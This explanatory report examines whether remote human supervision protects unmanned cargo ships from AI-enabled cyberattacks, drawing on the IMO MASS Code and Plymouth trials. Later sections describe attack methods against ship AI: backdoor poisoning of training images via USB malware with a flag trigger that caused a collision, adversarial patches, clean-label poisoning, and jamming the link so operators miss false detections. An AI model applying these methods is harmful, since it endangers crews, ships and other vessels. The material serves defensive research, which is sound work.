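# Partial human control of unmanned ships as a defence against AI-enabled cyberattack

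## Unmanned ships and the kinds of human control over them

An unmanned ship is one that can sail with no crew aboard. Software does most of the steering, and people in a control room, usually ashore, watch over it and can take charge. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules of international shipping, uses a wider term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), which also covers crewed ships that can operate to some degree without human action. Owners hope to save money, run their ships more efficiently and keep seafarers out of danger. Systems of this kind already work in harbours and at sea (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, *Foundation models on the bridge*, 2025). The MASS Code, a non-mandatory international code for cargo ships, has been in effect since 1 July 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*).

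An unmanned ship depends on computers, sensors and a radio link, and an attacker can attack any of them. The term "AI-enabled attack" covers both attacks that use AI as a tool, for instance to find weaknesses in the ship's software faster, and attacks on the AI that the ship itself relies on, for instance with a painted pattern that makes its camera software misread a vessel. One proposed defence is partial human control, in which software runs the ship most of the time and a person can supervise, approve or override what it does. How far that helps depends on which parts of the ship the person can see and command, and which parts the attacker can reach.

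### One voyage, part by part

An 80-metre container ship with nobody aboard might sail west through a Norwegian fjord three to four nautical miles wide, where ferries cross from both shores every half hour. Somebody has to settle the ship's route before it leaves. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the navigation software should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The master is the person responsible for the ship and, if the ship is unmanned, works ashore.

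Once the ship is under way, its sensors have to determine its position and detect everything nearby. A receiver for a satellite-navigation system, such as GPS, supplies the position. Radar detects shores and other vessels by their echoes, including in fog and at night. Cameras show what those vessels look like, and some ships add lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which each ship gives its identity, position, course and speed. Radar and cameras observe the surroundings directly, but AIS and satellite navigation rely on signals that others send, and a false signal can look just like a true one.

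The autonomous navigation system uses all this to steer the ship. In the designs that Christensen and colleagues describe, the software first detects objects, then merges radar echoes and AIS reports into a track for each vessel, which is an estimate of where it is and where it is heading. The next step is to avoid collisions. One common method simulates a limited set of courses and speeds a short way ahead and gives each a penalty based on the risk of collision, any breach of the international collision regulations (COLREG) and the effort of the manoeuvre. The ship takes the option with the lowest penalty, and the system repeats the calculation.

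If a ferry approaches from the north, on the container ship's right-hand side, COLREG requires the container ship to give way. Holding course would be too risky and turning left would break the rules too seriously, so the best option is to turn right and pass behind the ferry.

This method handles the geometry well but does not account for what a scene means. Shapes and speeds alone are not enough to determine the right response to a boat on fire or a flag warning of a diver in the water, so Christensen and colleagues want to add AI models that can interpret a scene. The method also depends on accurate tracks. Anyone who can shift the ferry half a mile on the track list will change the ship's course without altering the navigation code.

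The rudder and engine controllers convert the chosen course and speed into rudder angles and thrust. These controllers are operational technology, meaning computers that run physical machinery. The *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (2026), from the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), place engine monitoring and control inside a larger "autonomous ship controller" and examine its security alongside that of the communication system and the control centre ashore.

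That communication system, the link, carries sensor data and equipment readings to shore and brings commands back. It fails fairly often. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel of the Royal Navy and the University of Plymouth that connects to its control room through the Starlink satellite network. Bauza can lose contact for long periods, and must then either stop and drift with wind and tide or carry on with no operator in control and risk crossing someone else's path.

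The link connects the ship to the remote operations centre (ROC), which older sources call a shore control centre. The remote operator there monitors charts, camera views and alarms, and can override the ship, which means taking over functions the software has been running. If the ship can no longer operate within its set limits, it should enter a fallback state, a low-risk condition its designers chose in advance, such as stopping or holding position.

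### Degrees of autonomy, and a division by task

The best-known way to sort these ships is the IMO's scale of four degrees:

- Degree one: seafarers aboard operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
- Degree two: people at another location control the ship, and seafarers aboard can take over.
- Degree three: people at another location control the ship, and nobody is aboard.
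- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and acts by itself.

The IMO drew up this scale for a review of how its existing conventions would apply to such ships. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, written for the ship insurer West, reports that forms for ordinary crewed ships now include a question about their degree of autonomy. Crossley advises owners to answer "Not applicable", since the degrees have no mandatory status and were never meant to classify conventional ships. Lloyd's Register, a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them), published its own scale, with levels up to AL 6 for a fully autonomous ship, according to Marine Link's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016). The MASS Code has moved away from ranking whole ships. It instead addresses individual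 functions and how people design, limit and monitor each one (Shipping Australia, 2026).

The degrees are poorly suited to questions about attacks because they mainly record where the people are. Degree three places the controls ashore but does not specify whether the person there steers by hand or watches software steer, and those two people will notice different things when something goes wrong. Real vessels also fall between the categories. Walter and colleagues put Bauza between degrees three and four because either a control room or AI can steer it.

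Classifying control by the person's task is more useful here. In the simplest case, a person steers with plain tools such as chart, compass and radar. In the second, a person steers with decision support, where software suggests a course and the person decides whether to follow it. In the third, the software steers and a person supervises, ready to intervene. In the fourth, no person is involved. In the first three cases, the person may be on the bridge or in a control room a thousand miles away.

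DNV, another classification society, uses nearly the same categories in *The rise of automous shipping*. It likens decision support to a co-pilot. Supervised autonomy differs from decision support only in that the system acts "without waiting for acknowledgment". Even under "full autonomy", the top category, a human operator steps in when circumstances are exceptional. The operator's location matters for security because only a remote operator depends on the link. The scheme in DNV's *AROS Class Notations* therefore records location separately from the mode of operation, as onboard, off-ship or hybrid.

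Most proposals for human control as a defence concern the supervised ship, and supervision has variants of its own.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve or carry out an action. In the earlier example, the software detects the ferry coming from the north, works out a turn to the right, draws it on the operator's chart and waits. The operator checks the drawing against the radar picture and presses a key, and the ship turns. If the operator is too busy to respond or the link is down, the ship holds its course towards the ferry until another safeguard activates.

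With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The same turn appears on the same chart, but with a notice that it will begin in, say, ninety seconds. The ship then makes the turn unless the operator stops it or substitutes another.

So an operator's silence has opposite effects in the two arrangements, and an attacker can exploit either. If the attacker jams the link while the software is working properly, the ship that waits for approval never makes a turn it needs, while the ship that acts by itself passes safely behind the ferry. Now suppose the attacker leaves the link alone but broadcasts AIS reports of a ferry that does not exist, so that the software plans a turn towards the rocks. Waiting for approval then saves the ship, provided the operator checks the turn before approving it, but an inattentive operator on the loop lets the ship run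 aground.

The choice between approval and veto hardly matters if the attack removes the real ferry from the software's tracks. The software then plans no turn, so nothing appears on the chart for the operator to approve or veto, and the operator has to spot the ferry unprompted.

*Partial human control* covers both arrangements and mixtures of them. Christensen and colleagues built one such mixture and ran it on a vessel in a harbour. In their system, an unusual scene triggers an alert, the software picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set that has already passed safety checks, and the operator can take over at any moment with a joystick that overrides the software. The software never edits the voyage plan. In the fjord example, such a ship would avoid the ferry without asking, but it would need the master's approval to take a different route to port, and the joystick would immediately override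 the software in either case.

"Partial human control" is a descriptive phrase, and no rule or standard fixes its meaning. It differs from "meaningful human control", an established term in the ethics of autonomous systems. Meaningful human control is a standard that an arrangement can fail to meet, whereas a ship can be under partial human control even if its supervisor achieves nothing. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether meaningful human control is viable at sea.

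### Why a person might help, and why not

The argument for human control is that a person may notice what deceived software does not, and can then act by another route. If an attacker feeds the container ship false satellite positions that place it half a mile south of where it really is, the navigation system steers north to correct an error that does not exist. Its calculations are right, given its inputs. An operator who sees on camera that the northern shore is much closer than the chart allows can stop the ship without knowing who is interfering with the satellite signal or how. This works because the override can bypass the deceived software; the MASS Code calls for means of override that are independent of the systems they control. *Keeping the human element to secure autonomous shipping operations*, a risk analysis of planned autonomous operations on European waterways, similarly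 recommends that designers build in ways to bring a human into the loop, because sensors, computer vision and onboard AI open the way to attacks that the industry has little experience with. Shipping Australia (2025) wants people in or on the loop for operations critical to safety or cybersecurity, at least until AI has matured and passed validation. These arguments are based on how the systems work, not on measurements of how often an operator would catch the false position.

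This defence is doubtful because the operator sees the ship only through systems that the attacker may also have reached. An officer on the bridge who distrusts the screen can look out of the window, but a remote operator cannot. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a proposal for certifying autonomous ships, would require the operator's display to show the surroundings, sensor data, the state of the equipment, the ship's proposed path and how well the system is performing. All of this information comes from the ship's own sensors and computers over the link. If the intruder in the fjord can alter the camera picture as well as the satellite position, the northern shore will look as far away as it does on the chart, and the agreement between the two screens will falsely reassure the operator. The override is also vulnerable, because the command to stop has to travel back over a link that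 the attacker may have cut.

Adding a person also gives the attacker a new target. The same risk analysis that recommends bringing humans into the loop lists exhausting the staff ashore as a possible goal of an attack, and a flood of false alarms would be an obvious way to do it. Walter and colleagues note that full autonomy could reduce some of the risk from hacking, spoofing and jamming of remote communications. This counts against keeping a supervisor, but full autonomy would not protect a ship whose onboard AI is under attack.

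The value of human control therefore depends largely on whether the operator has at least one source of information and one means of acting that the attacker does not control. Some of these need not pass through the ship. For example, the operator could check the false position by telephoning the harbour's traffic service and asking where its radar shows the container ship. An intruder in the ship's systems could not alter that radar reading.

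## What a human supervisor does in practice, and what the rules require

Few cargo ships sail with nobody aboard, and on ships with autonomous functions, a crew usually shares the work with people ashore. The Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian container ship built to sail unmanned with technology from Kongsberg, entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew still aboard. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs its larger ships with small crews while staff in control rooms ashore do part of the work. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project has used four vessels and two remote operations centres in the second stage of its trials, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Small unmanned craft are better established. *The MASS Master* (2025), an article in a shipping-law journal, describes them as in common use for seabed surveys and data collection, and armed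 forces use them extensively.

There is therefore little practice to draw on for large unmanned ships. The MASS Code, whose text IMO printed as an annex to the same report, outlines in detail how people should supervise such ships, but its rules are a poor guide to what a tired operator does at night.

### A watch ashore

Suppose the container ship in the fjord has a master and a remote operator in a centre down the coast. The operator keeps the watch, as an officer on a bridge would, and the master is responsible for the ship. Under the Code, only one master is responsible at any time, although command can pass to another during the voyage. The master can work ashore when nobody is aboard, but should be on the ship if any crew or other persons are. Read literally, this applies even when the only person aboard is a technician who has come to repair a radar.

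The Code sets no minimum number of operators. Instead, the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, issues one document setting the minimum staff for the ship and another for the centre. Both have to allow for emergencies as well as quiet watches. A centre that runs several ships also needs an approved plan for covering them all. Operators should meet at least the standards of STCW, the convention on seafarer training, and have extra training in remote operation.

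Besides a view of the sea, the operator at the control station needs information that an officer on a bridge rarely has to ask for. The Code's list includes whether the link is working, which systems the operator can command, and who currently has control. The station should also show the condition of the equipment and warn when the ship or the control centre is operating outside its design limits.

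Much of the rest concerns alarms. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that IMO is also preparing standards for alarms in engine control rooms, because too many alarms can overwhelm people in a crisis. For unmanned ships, each situation should produce a single alert where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. The sound should direct the operator to the display used to deal with the problem. A station that covers several ships should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

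Under the alarm chapter, an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, a high grade of alert. This could matter a good deal in an attack. If three ships in the same fjord all report a sudden shift in position, a false satellite signal is a more likely cause than three broken receivers, and an operator who sees the three reports together is much more likely to work that out.

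### Which decisions the software keeps

The Code allows the division of work between software and people to vary from ship to ship. Voyage planning, awareness of the surroundings, collision avoidance and following the route can each be autonomous or remotely operated. The owner proposes a division in a document called the concept of operations, and a task allocation summary sets out who does what in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The flag state approves both as part of certifying the ship.

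The master must still approve the voyage plan. The software should then keep the ship within set limits of deviation from the planned route and alert the master if circumstances require a departure from it. If a grounded tanker closed the fjord, for example, the software would have to alert the master, and any new plan would need approval before it took effect.

This arrangement detects ordinary difficulties better than deception. The software measures the ship's distance from the planned route using the same position it steers by. If that position is false, the ship can be half a mile off the route while the software calculates that it is exactly on it. The calculated distance stays within the limit, so the master receives no alert.

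### Passing control back and forth

On an ordinary voyage, a crew may take the ship out of harbour and then hand control to the centre, one operator relieves another at the end of a watch, and one centre may hand control to another. In all these transfers, the Code allows only one place to have control at a time. Both the ship and the centre should show clearly which place that is, the handover should include all the necessary information, and someone should be in control throughout. A new master or watchkeeper should have enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility.

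Confusion over steering has contributed to a fatal collision even on a crewed ship. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, 2025) recounts that the crew believed they had lost steering and mishandled the controls while transferring control, so the ship veered off course. No attacker was involved, and the crew were aboard the ship, unlike a remote operator.

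Control also moves between software and people. In a *handover*, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the operator. In a *takeover*, the operator detects the problem and takes control. The difference matters in an attack because deceived software often detects no problem, so the operator must notice it unprompted and take over.

### The MASS Code on human oversight

IMO adopted the Code on 21 May 2026. It is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" throughout. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026), and IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. It does not cover warships.

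How firm the Code's provisions are also depends on which part they are in. Those on human responsibility and oversight are in a part that applies to every ship under the Code. The detailed chapters on navigation, connectivity and remote operation are in another part, and a flag state can agree to waive a chapter in that part depending on what the ship does and how it operates. A waiver clearly makes sense for a ship with no remote operations centre, but the strictest wording on override is also in the part that a flag state can waive.

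Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene when necessary. Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that maritime regulation used to organise the master's authority around the bridge. The Code keeps the master's role but allows the master to work from elsewhere. He adds that the Code does not determine international responsibility. If an intruder runs the container ship aground, the master is the person in charge under the Code, but other law must determine who is responsible for the damage.

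The master and operators can fulfil their duty to intervene only if they can follow what the ship is doing. They should therefore be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. The software has to give them accurate and timely information, including indicators of how each task is going, and let them take over quickly enough to keep the risk low. They should have "ample time" to understand the situation and assume control.

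The Code gives no figure for how long "ample" is, and a single figure would hardly suit both an open ocean and a fjord full of ferries, so each flag state has to decide ship by ship. Under the Code, operators should also always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. That is hard for someone who has watched a ship run normally for six hours. To address this, the Code provides that watch duties should be designed to keep people attentive, but it leaves the method to the companies.

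#### An independent override, but not an independent view

The provision most useful against an attack calls for an independent means of override, which should be simple to operate and take effect immediately.

The navigation chapter sets no matching requirement for the operator's information. The navigation system should continuously monitor its surroundings and make its information and analysis accessible, but an operator could comply fully with this while looking only at the output of the system under attack. The fire chapter is stricter, since the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. Stability software should likewise be open to constant supervision by a separate function or a person able to detect its failures.

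A flag state could fill the gap through the Code's general provisions, which call for a risk assessment that includes cyber incidents and for independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk. Under these provisions, an authority could require a radar picture that reaches the operator without passing through the navigation software. But the authority would have to think of this itself, and it seems strange to leave that to chance when the defence depends on a person noticing what deceived software misses.

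#### The link and the centre

The link should have enough capacity and reliability for safe operation, and a single failure should not reduce its capacity. Delay is one of the factors to consider, but again there is no numerical limit on it. The ship and the centre should monitor the link's performance, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary.

If the link's capacity falls, the most important data should go first, in an order settled beforehand. A designer might well rank video low because it takes far more capacity than a position report. In the fjord, however, the operator needs the camera to see that the satellite position is wrong. If video ranked low, an attacker could remove that check just by slowing the link, while the ship's reports kept arriving.

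Under the Code, the systems at both ends should also verify that data come from an authorised source and have arrived unaltered. This would stop an outsider from inserting false commands. It does not protect against a false satellite signal, because the ship will calculate the wrong position and send it under its own valid credentials.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag state. An inspector has to test the centre and its connection with the ship, and a failure at the centre should not leave the ship in an unsafe condition. Other provisions cover a centre that an intruder has compromised. The centre and the ship both keep records, and the ship's systems should store theirs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the automated decisions. These records would be very useful after a grounding, but if an intruder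 entered two months earlier, the only traces may have been in records that no longer exist.

Before final approval, the owner has to test the ship under a plan that takes account of its cybersecurity features and its response to incorrect or unexpected inputs. Operators should take part in realistic trials, and simulation cannot replace full-scale testing. However, the plan's listed considerations do not include whether an operator notices a plausible false input. A ship could therefore pass because its override works well, even if operators would not realise they needed to use it.

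### What IMO has postponed

Governments adopted the Code knowing that much of it was untried. At the May session, according to IMO, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with remote operations centres to decide whether one could count as an extension of the ship's bridge. The final text lets each flag state treat a centre that way. The Cook Islands argued that the draft gave too little attention to the human element. Another view was that connectivity needed an analysis of network capacity and an oversight scheme like the one for maritime distress communications. Saudi Arabia had proposed provisions on how people and automation interact, which the committee deferred to a later "experience-building phase", when governments will collect data on how the Code works.

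The binding version of the code is due for adoption in 2030 and would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that unrealistic and suggested 2036. DNV notes that IMO can adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the rules may be fixed before all the evidence has been gathered.

The committee's next session, MSC 112, is in December 2026. Its working group is due to design the experience-building phase, which the May session had no time to discuss, along with a reporting template and a specification for the data store. The draft task list does not include any change to the Code's provisions on human oversight. If the reporting template has no field for attacks that operators missed or false alarms that they acted on, governments may write the binding code without knowing how often either happens.

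### Sharing the work during a cyber incident

The Code gives the operator authority to intervene but little guidance on how operator and software should divide the work during an attack. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones studied this problem through 76 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has set topics but can ask follow-up questions. They chose participants for their expertise from shipping companies, equipment makers, universities, and national and international bodies, and also included members of the future workforce. The participants worked in 16 countries across Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania. Twenty-one were former ship's officers, 17 of them deck officers, and 18 participants had experience in maritime cybersecurity. The researchers identified themes from the answers instead of sorting the answers into preset categories.

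The study describes a change from software that supports a person's decisions to human-autonomy teaming. In the older arrangement, the person has full authority. In human-autonomy teaming, the person has only part of the authority, and the person and software work as a unit with separate roles. Those roles need to be clear before an incident, because otherwise the operator and the software may each leave a task to the other during it.

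Palbar Misas and colleagues aim for cyber resilience, meaning that the ship keeps operating safely during an active attack. They consider completely secure ship systems unfeasible, so they favour response procedures written beforehand and rehearsed in simulators. They also want operators to help design systems and training, and the centre's managers to pass operators' complaints and suggestions back to the developers. A 2024 presentation by Palbar Misas, *Developments in Human Autonomy Teaming for Maritime Cybersecurity Resilience*, divides the strategies between the organisation, which settles responsibility and control measures, and the operators, who handle intervention.

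In the case of the false position in the fjord, the organisation would decide months earlier that an operator may stop the ship on suspicion alone, and who should telephone the traffic service. The operator compares the radar with the chart and decides whether to stop. Meanwhile, the software can keep avoiding nearby vessels, because it can measure their distance and bearing by radar without knowing the ship's own position on the chart.

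Crewed ships already have procedures for cyber incidents, including checklists and a flow chart called the Cyber Emergency Response Procedure. Under this procedure, the parties involved ashore depend on whether the ship can recover fully or must carry on in a reduced mode. These procedures are hard to transfer to unmanned ships, which may have nobody aboard during an attack to see what is really happening or to work a machine by hand. Palbar Misas and colleagues conclude that mariners' existing cyber training must be expanded and adapted for people who will supervise from ashore.

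Some content for such training exists. DNV's 2022 competence standard for remote operators places cyberattacks under emergency handling. In 2023 the MASSPeople working group proposed to IMO that support staff should carry out protective measures, operators should run them and respond to attacks, and managers should oversee them. One published course outline gives 35 per cent of its hours to cybersecurity and data management, but its designers relied on a questionnaire and consulted no specialists in maritime cybersecurity. An earlier study by Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and colleagues (2024) used tabletop exercises, questionnaires and a full bridge simulator, and found that future navigators will need new skills for remote monitoring, supervision and intervention, including managing cyber incidents.

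It is unsurprising that the 76 experts thought operators needed more training. Interviews are a good way to discover which roles are unclear and which skills people in the industry think are missing, but they cannot establish that trained operators catch more attacks than untrained ones, or catch them sooner. The IMO plans to start with general provisions in the voluntary Code, then issue guidance, and introduce mandatory training standards at some later stage. Until then, operators' preparation will vary with the flag state and the employer.

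### Can control at sea be meaningful?

A well-trained operator with a legal duty and a stop button may still have no real influence over what happens. Albrecht and colleagues argue that this problem has no solution in some maritime applications. In their account, the demand for meaningful human control is mainly meant to ensure that someone is responsible when a system causes harm. But putting a person back into an AI-driven system limits what the system can do and meets technical and conceptual barriers. They conclude only that these problems make meaningful human control unworkable for some uses at sea.

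The experimental vessel Bauza's long losses of contact illustrate a technical barrier to supervision. During an outage, its supervisors may know what the vessel should be doing, but they cannot check what it is doing or change its course. On a cargo ship under the MASS Code, the master would be responsible throughout such an outage. Even with a perfect link, there is a conceptual difficulty. If operators approve every turn because they lack the time or information to judge it, their approval puts a name to the decision but adds no judgement. They would approve turns just as readily if an attacker controlled the software's inputs.

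Others reply that people exercise control long before an emergency. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* gives the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to a bird strike in 2009. The pilots had only minutes before they landed on the Hudson River. The article attributes their success both to their skill and to decades of work on cockpit design, simulator training and teamwork. It argues that people can build control into unmanned ships in the same way.

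A 2026 open-access book from the MIDAS research project makes the case at greater length, with examples from aviation, shipping, energy and transport. According to The Maritime Executive's review, *How Can We Keep Humans in Control of Autonomous Systems*, the book's contributors argue that safety cannot be added to finished technology, and that designers have to consider the operator's role from the start. They trace serious accidents to poor alignment between technology, organisations and the way people work.

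On this view the Bauza problem looks less severe. People choose the fallback state in advance, so a ship that stops by itself when the link fails is following their decision. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether that counts as human control. A prior decision may be enough if the purpose is to have someone responsible, since a designer or an owner made it. But it can defeat an attacker only in situations that the designers foresaw, and attackers look for situations that they did not.

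The Hudson landing is also a weaker precedent for cyberattack than for breakdown. The pilots were in the aircraft and could see the river, and a bird strike does not falsify the instruments. Preparation helped them respond to a failure they knew about. An operator looking at a false but consistent picture must first suspect it, and training can help with that only if some evidence disagrees with the rest. The operator therefore needs an independent view, which the navigation chapter omits. Whether a design provides one is a test of whether its designers have built control in or merely assumed it.

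The Code partly addresses ships that fail the test by providing that companies should not give remote operators any task they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre. If companies took this seriously, they would keep a crew aboard wherever supervision from shore cannot work, and the owner would lose much of the saving that led them to want an unmanned ship.

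## How AI-enabled attacks reach an unmanned ship

Whether a supervisor ashore can protect the container ship in the fjord depends a good deal on what the attacker targets. An attacker can use AI to break into ordinary computers, in which case the ship's own AI may play no part. Or an attacker can deceive the AI that detects other vessels and steers around them, perhaps with just a printed sheet of plastic. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues the techniques used in ordinary intrusions, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. *Cyber risk assessment of cyber-enabled autonomous cargo vessel* (Yousaf, Amro and colleagues, 2024) draws on both.

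### Intruders who use AI

An intrusion usually starts far from the ship. Suppose a firm that services the container ship's engines has an account for remote maintenance, and nobody closed it when an employee left. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, can search for weaknesses at thousands of firms and will find such an account sooner or later. An attacker can also try to get in by sending someone at the remote operations centre a message in good Norwegian that mentions the right ship and supplier.

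The intruder then has to get from the supplier's or the office's computers to the ones the ship depends on. SUTD treats the control centre as a pathway into the ship, because its purpose is to send commands there, and warns that a compromise of one system can spread through connected systems. Once there, the intruder might lock the operators' screens and demand money, stop the engine in the path of the ferries, or alter the position data so that the navigation software steers wrongly.

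Human attackers could do all of this without AI, but AI makes it cheaper and quicker. Until recently, that was mostly a prediction. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

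*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, attackers now combine AI models with software that security testers built to probe their clients' networks. They use cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with a human attacker who lacks these tools, the software works faster, searches exhaustively, adjusts at once when an attempt fails, and costs little to run. An AI agent can find in minutes an unrevoked access key that could once have gone unnoticed for years.

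The NCSC also stressed that the weaknesses are old. It said the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That post describes what attackers have been doing. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published a week later, is about how fast the most advanced models are improving, so the two are compatible even though they sound like different opinions.

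On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The American cybersecurity agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The sectors the FBI named were government and law enforcement, so applying the warning to ships is an inference, although a fairly safe one for the control centre, which depends on the same kinds of accounts and servers as any other office.

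### What speed does to a human defence

A remote operator monitors the ship rather than its network, so in the chain above the operator would first notice trouble at the last step, when a screen locks or the ship turns for no apparent reason. Other staff or monitoring software have to catch everything before that. The NCSC considers the present tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but it warns that future ones may be stealthier. Even a noisy attack can go unnoticed at a small shipping company if nobody monitors its network at night, and an AI agent can attack at any hour.

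Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants software to contain such attacks automatically but people to approve payments. ARTEX is one of the tools that attackers have adopted. This division seems right because containment has to keep pace with the intruder, while a payment can wait until someone has made a telephone call.

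The same division would suit a shipping company, up to a point. Software could block a suspicious account within seconds, and the operator could then decide whether the ship should carry on. But isolating a computer by mistake is more serious at sea than in an office, where staff would lose an hour's work. If the centre isolates the computer that runs the link, the operator loses sight of a moving ship, and an attacker who has learnt what triggers the isolation could trigger it just as the ferries cross. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, has also warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. For now, automatic containment probably has to follow simple rules that people have written and tested beforehand.

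AI can speed up an intrusion, but it does not make the ship move faster. From the middle of a fjord three nautical miles wide, a ship making 12 knots needs more than seven minutes to reach either shore. An AI agent may have needed only minutes to break in, but the remote operator still has those seven minutes to respond, provided the display is accurate. Faster intrusions therefore weaken human control mainly in the early stages of an attack, where the operator could do little anyway. They matter less at the end, when a person can see the ship going the wrong way and stop it.

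### Attacks on the AI that detects and steers

An attacker may be able to deceive the ship's AI without a password, by altering the scene in front of the camera, sending false radio signals, or tampering with the pictures used to train the software to recognise vessels. The resulting error then passes through the ship's normal calculations. If the camera software misses a ferry and no other sensor detects it, the ship does not turn, even though every later part of the system has worked correctly.

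Nor should the operator expect a handover, since remotely controlled ships cannot judge their own competence, which SUTD describes as a critical limitation.

The University of Plymouth has done much of the testing of such attacks on real vessels. *Adversarial AI testcases for maritime autonomous systems* (April 2023), which reports its first published trials, found that several attacks worked at sea, with varying severity, but that their effects differed from those in the laboratory. Light, waves and movement change what a camera records, so an attack that succeeds on a still photograph may fail on the water.

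In December of that year, Walter and colleagues reported attacks on the component that takes over steering when Bauza, the experimental vessel, loses contact with its control room, as it often does. Bauza then continues its mission unless its camera detects any object ahead, in which case it stops and waits for the link to return. The software used one camera, with no second sensor to check it against and no defences against adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make an AI system misjudge what it perceives.

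If the software missed a vessel, the error could therefore lead to a collision, while a false detection would leave Bauza stationary in the water.

#### The flag, the patch and the pixels

One test produced a collision. The researchers used malware on a USB device to alter the software's training pictures, so that the software would learn to recognise vessels normally except when a vessel displayed a certain multicoloured pattern. This is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Most of the antivirus programs they tried did not detect the malware. It also altered the pictures that developers use to check accuracy, so the finished model appeared to work correctly.

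At sea, the boat behaved normally until the trigger came into view. The software then stopped recognising the vessel displaying the trigger, and the boat ran into that vessel. For safety, the team ran its riskier trials on a much smaller boat with the same software, and a person kept manual control of the throttle.

This attack can be AI-enabled in both senses. It begins with an ordinary intrusion into a developer's computer, which an attacker could now hand to an AI agent, and ends months later with a deceived ship. Checking the training pictures helps only in part. The Plymouth team trained a detector that found 71 per cent of poisoned pictures, and 88 per cent of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) studies a subtler attack, "clean-label" poisoning, on software that detects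 buoys, vessels and kayaks. The attacker slightly changes the pictures but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes the software miss or misread whatever displays it, and an attacker can make one without access to the training pictures. Walter and colleagues digitally added a patch to the wheelhouse of a vessel in a picture, and the software no longer detected the vessel. They consider this one of the most likely attacks on Bauza, since a patch that works against one model often works against others. Their evidence for it is weaker than for the backdoor, however, because they did not test the patch on a real vessel, and the software's confidence in detecting the pictured vessel in rain and waves was only 0.57 before they added the patch.

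Researchers changed individual pixels throughout a picture of a boat. The detection software's confidence that it had found a boat fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, the level under which it ignores a detection. But the researchers judged this attack impractical at sea, because the attacker would have to alter the camera's pictures inside the vessel as they arrived, up to 60 times a second. Anyone with that much access could probably take over the steering by simpler means.

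A supervisor could not have seen the error that led to the collision, because this software steers only when the link is down. While the link works, Bauza's operator sees the camera picture with a box around each object that the software has detected. A vessel with a large bright flag and no box around it ought to look odd, and the brightest patterns, which a person would find hardest to overlook, were also the ones that deceived the software from furthest away. An attacker could jam the link so that the operator would not see the missing box, then display the flag to deceive the software.

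#### Checking one sensor against another

Bauza's reliance on a single camera was an obvious weakness. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans challenges and opportunities for autonomous maritime vehicles* reports that AI with a single stream of input is particularly vulnerable. It describes a model for recognising submarines that researchers manipulated into identifying one as an unrelated object.

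The Plymouth team's next step was to compare sensors. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, used radar, AIS and camera recordings from Bauza. Their system starts with the confidence that the ordinary software gives each contact, meaning each object it reports. It then makes three checks. Do the other sensors also detect the contact? Do they put it in the same place? Do details such as its size agree? Each check raises or lowers the confidence by a fixed amount:

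*final confidence = initial confidence ± d₁ ± d₂ ± d₃, kept between 0 and 1*

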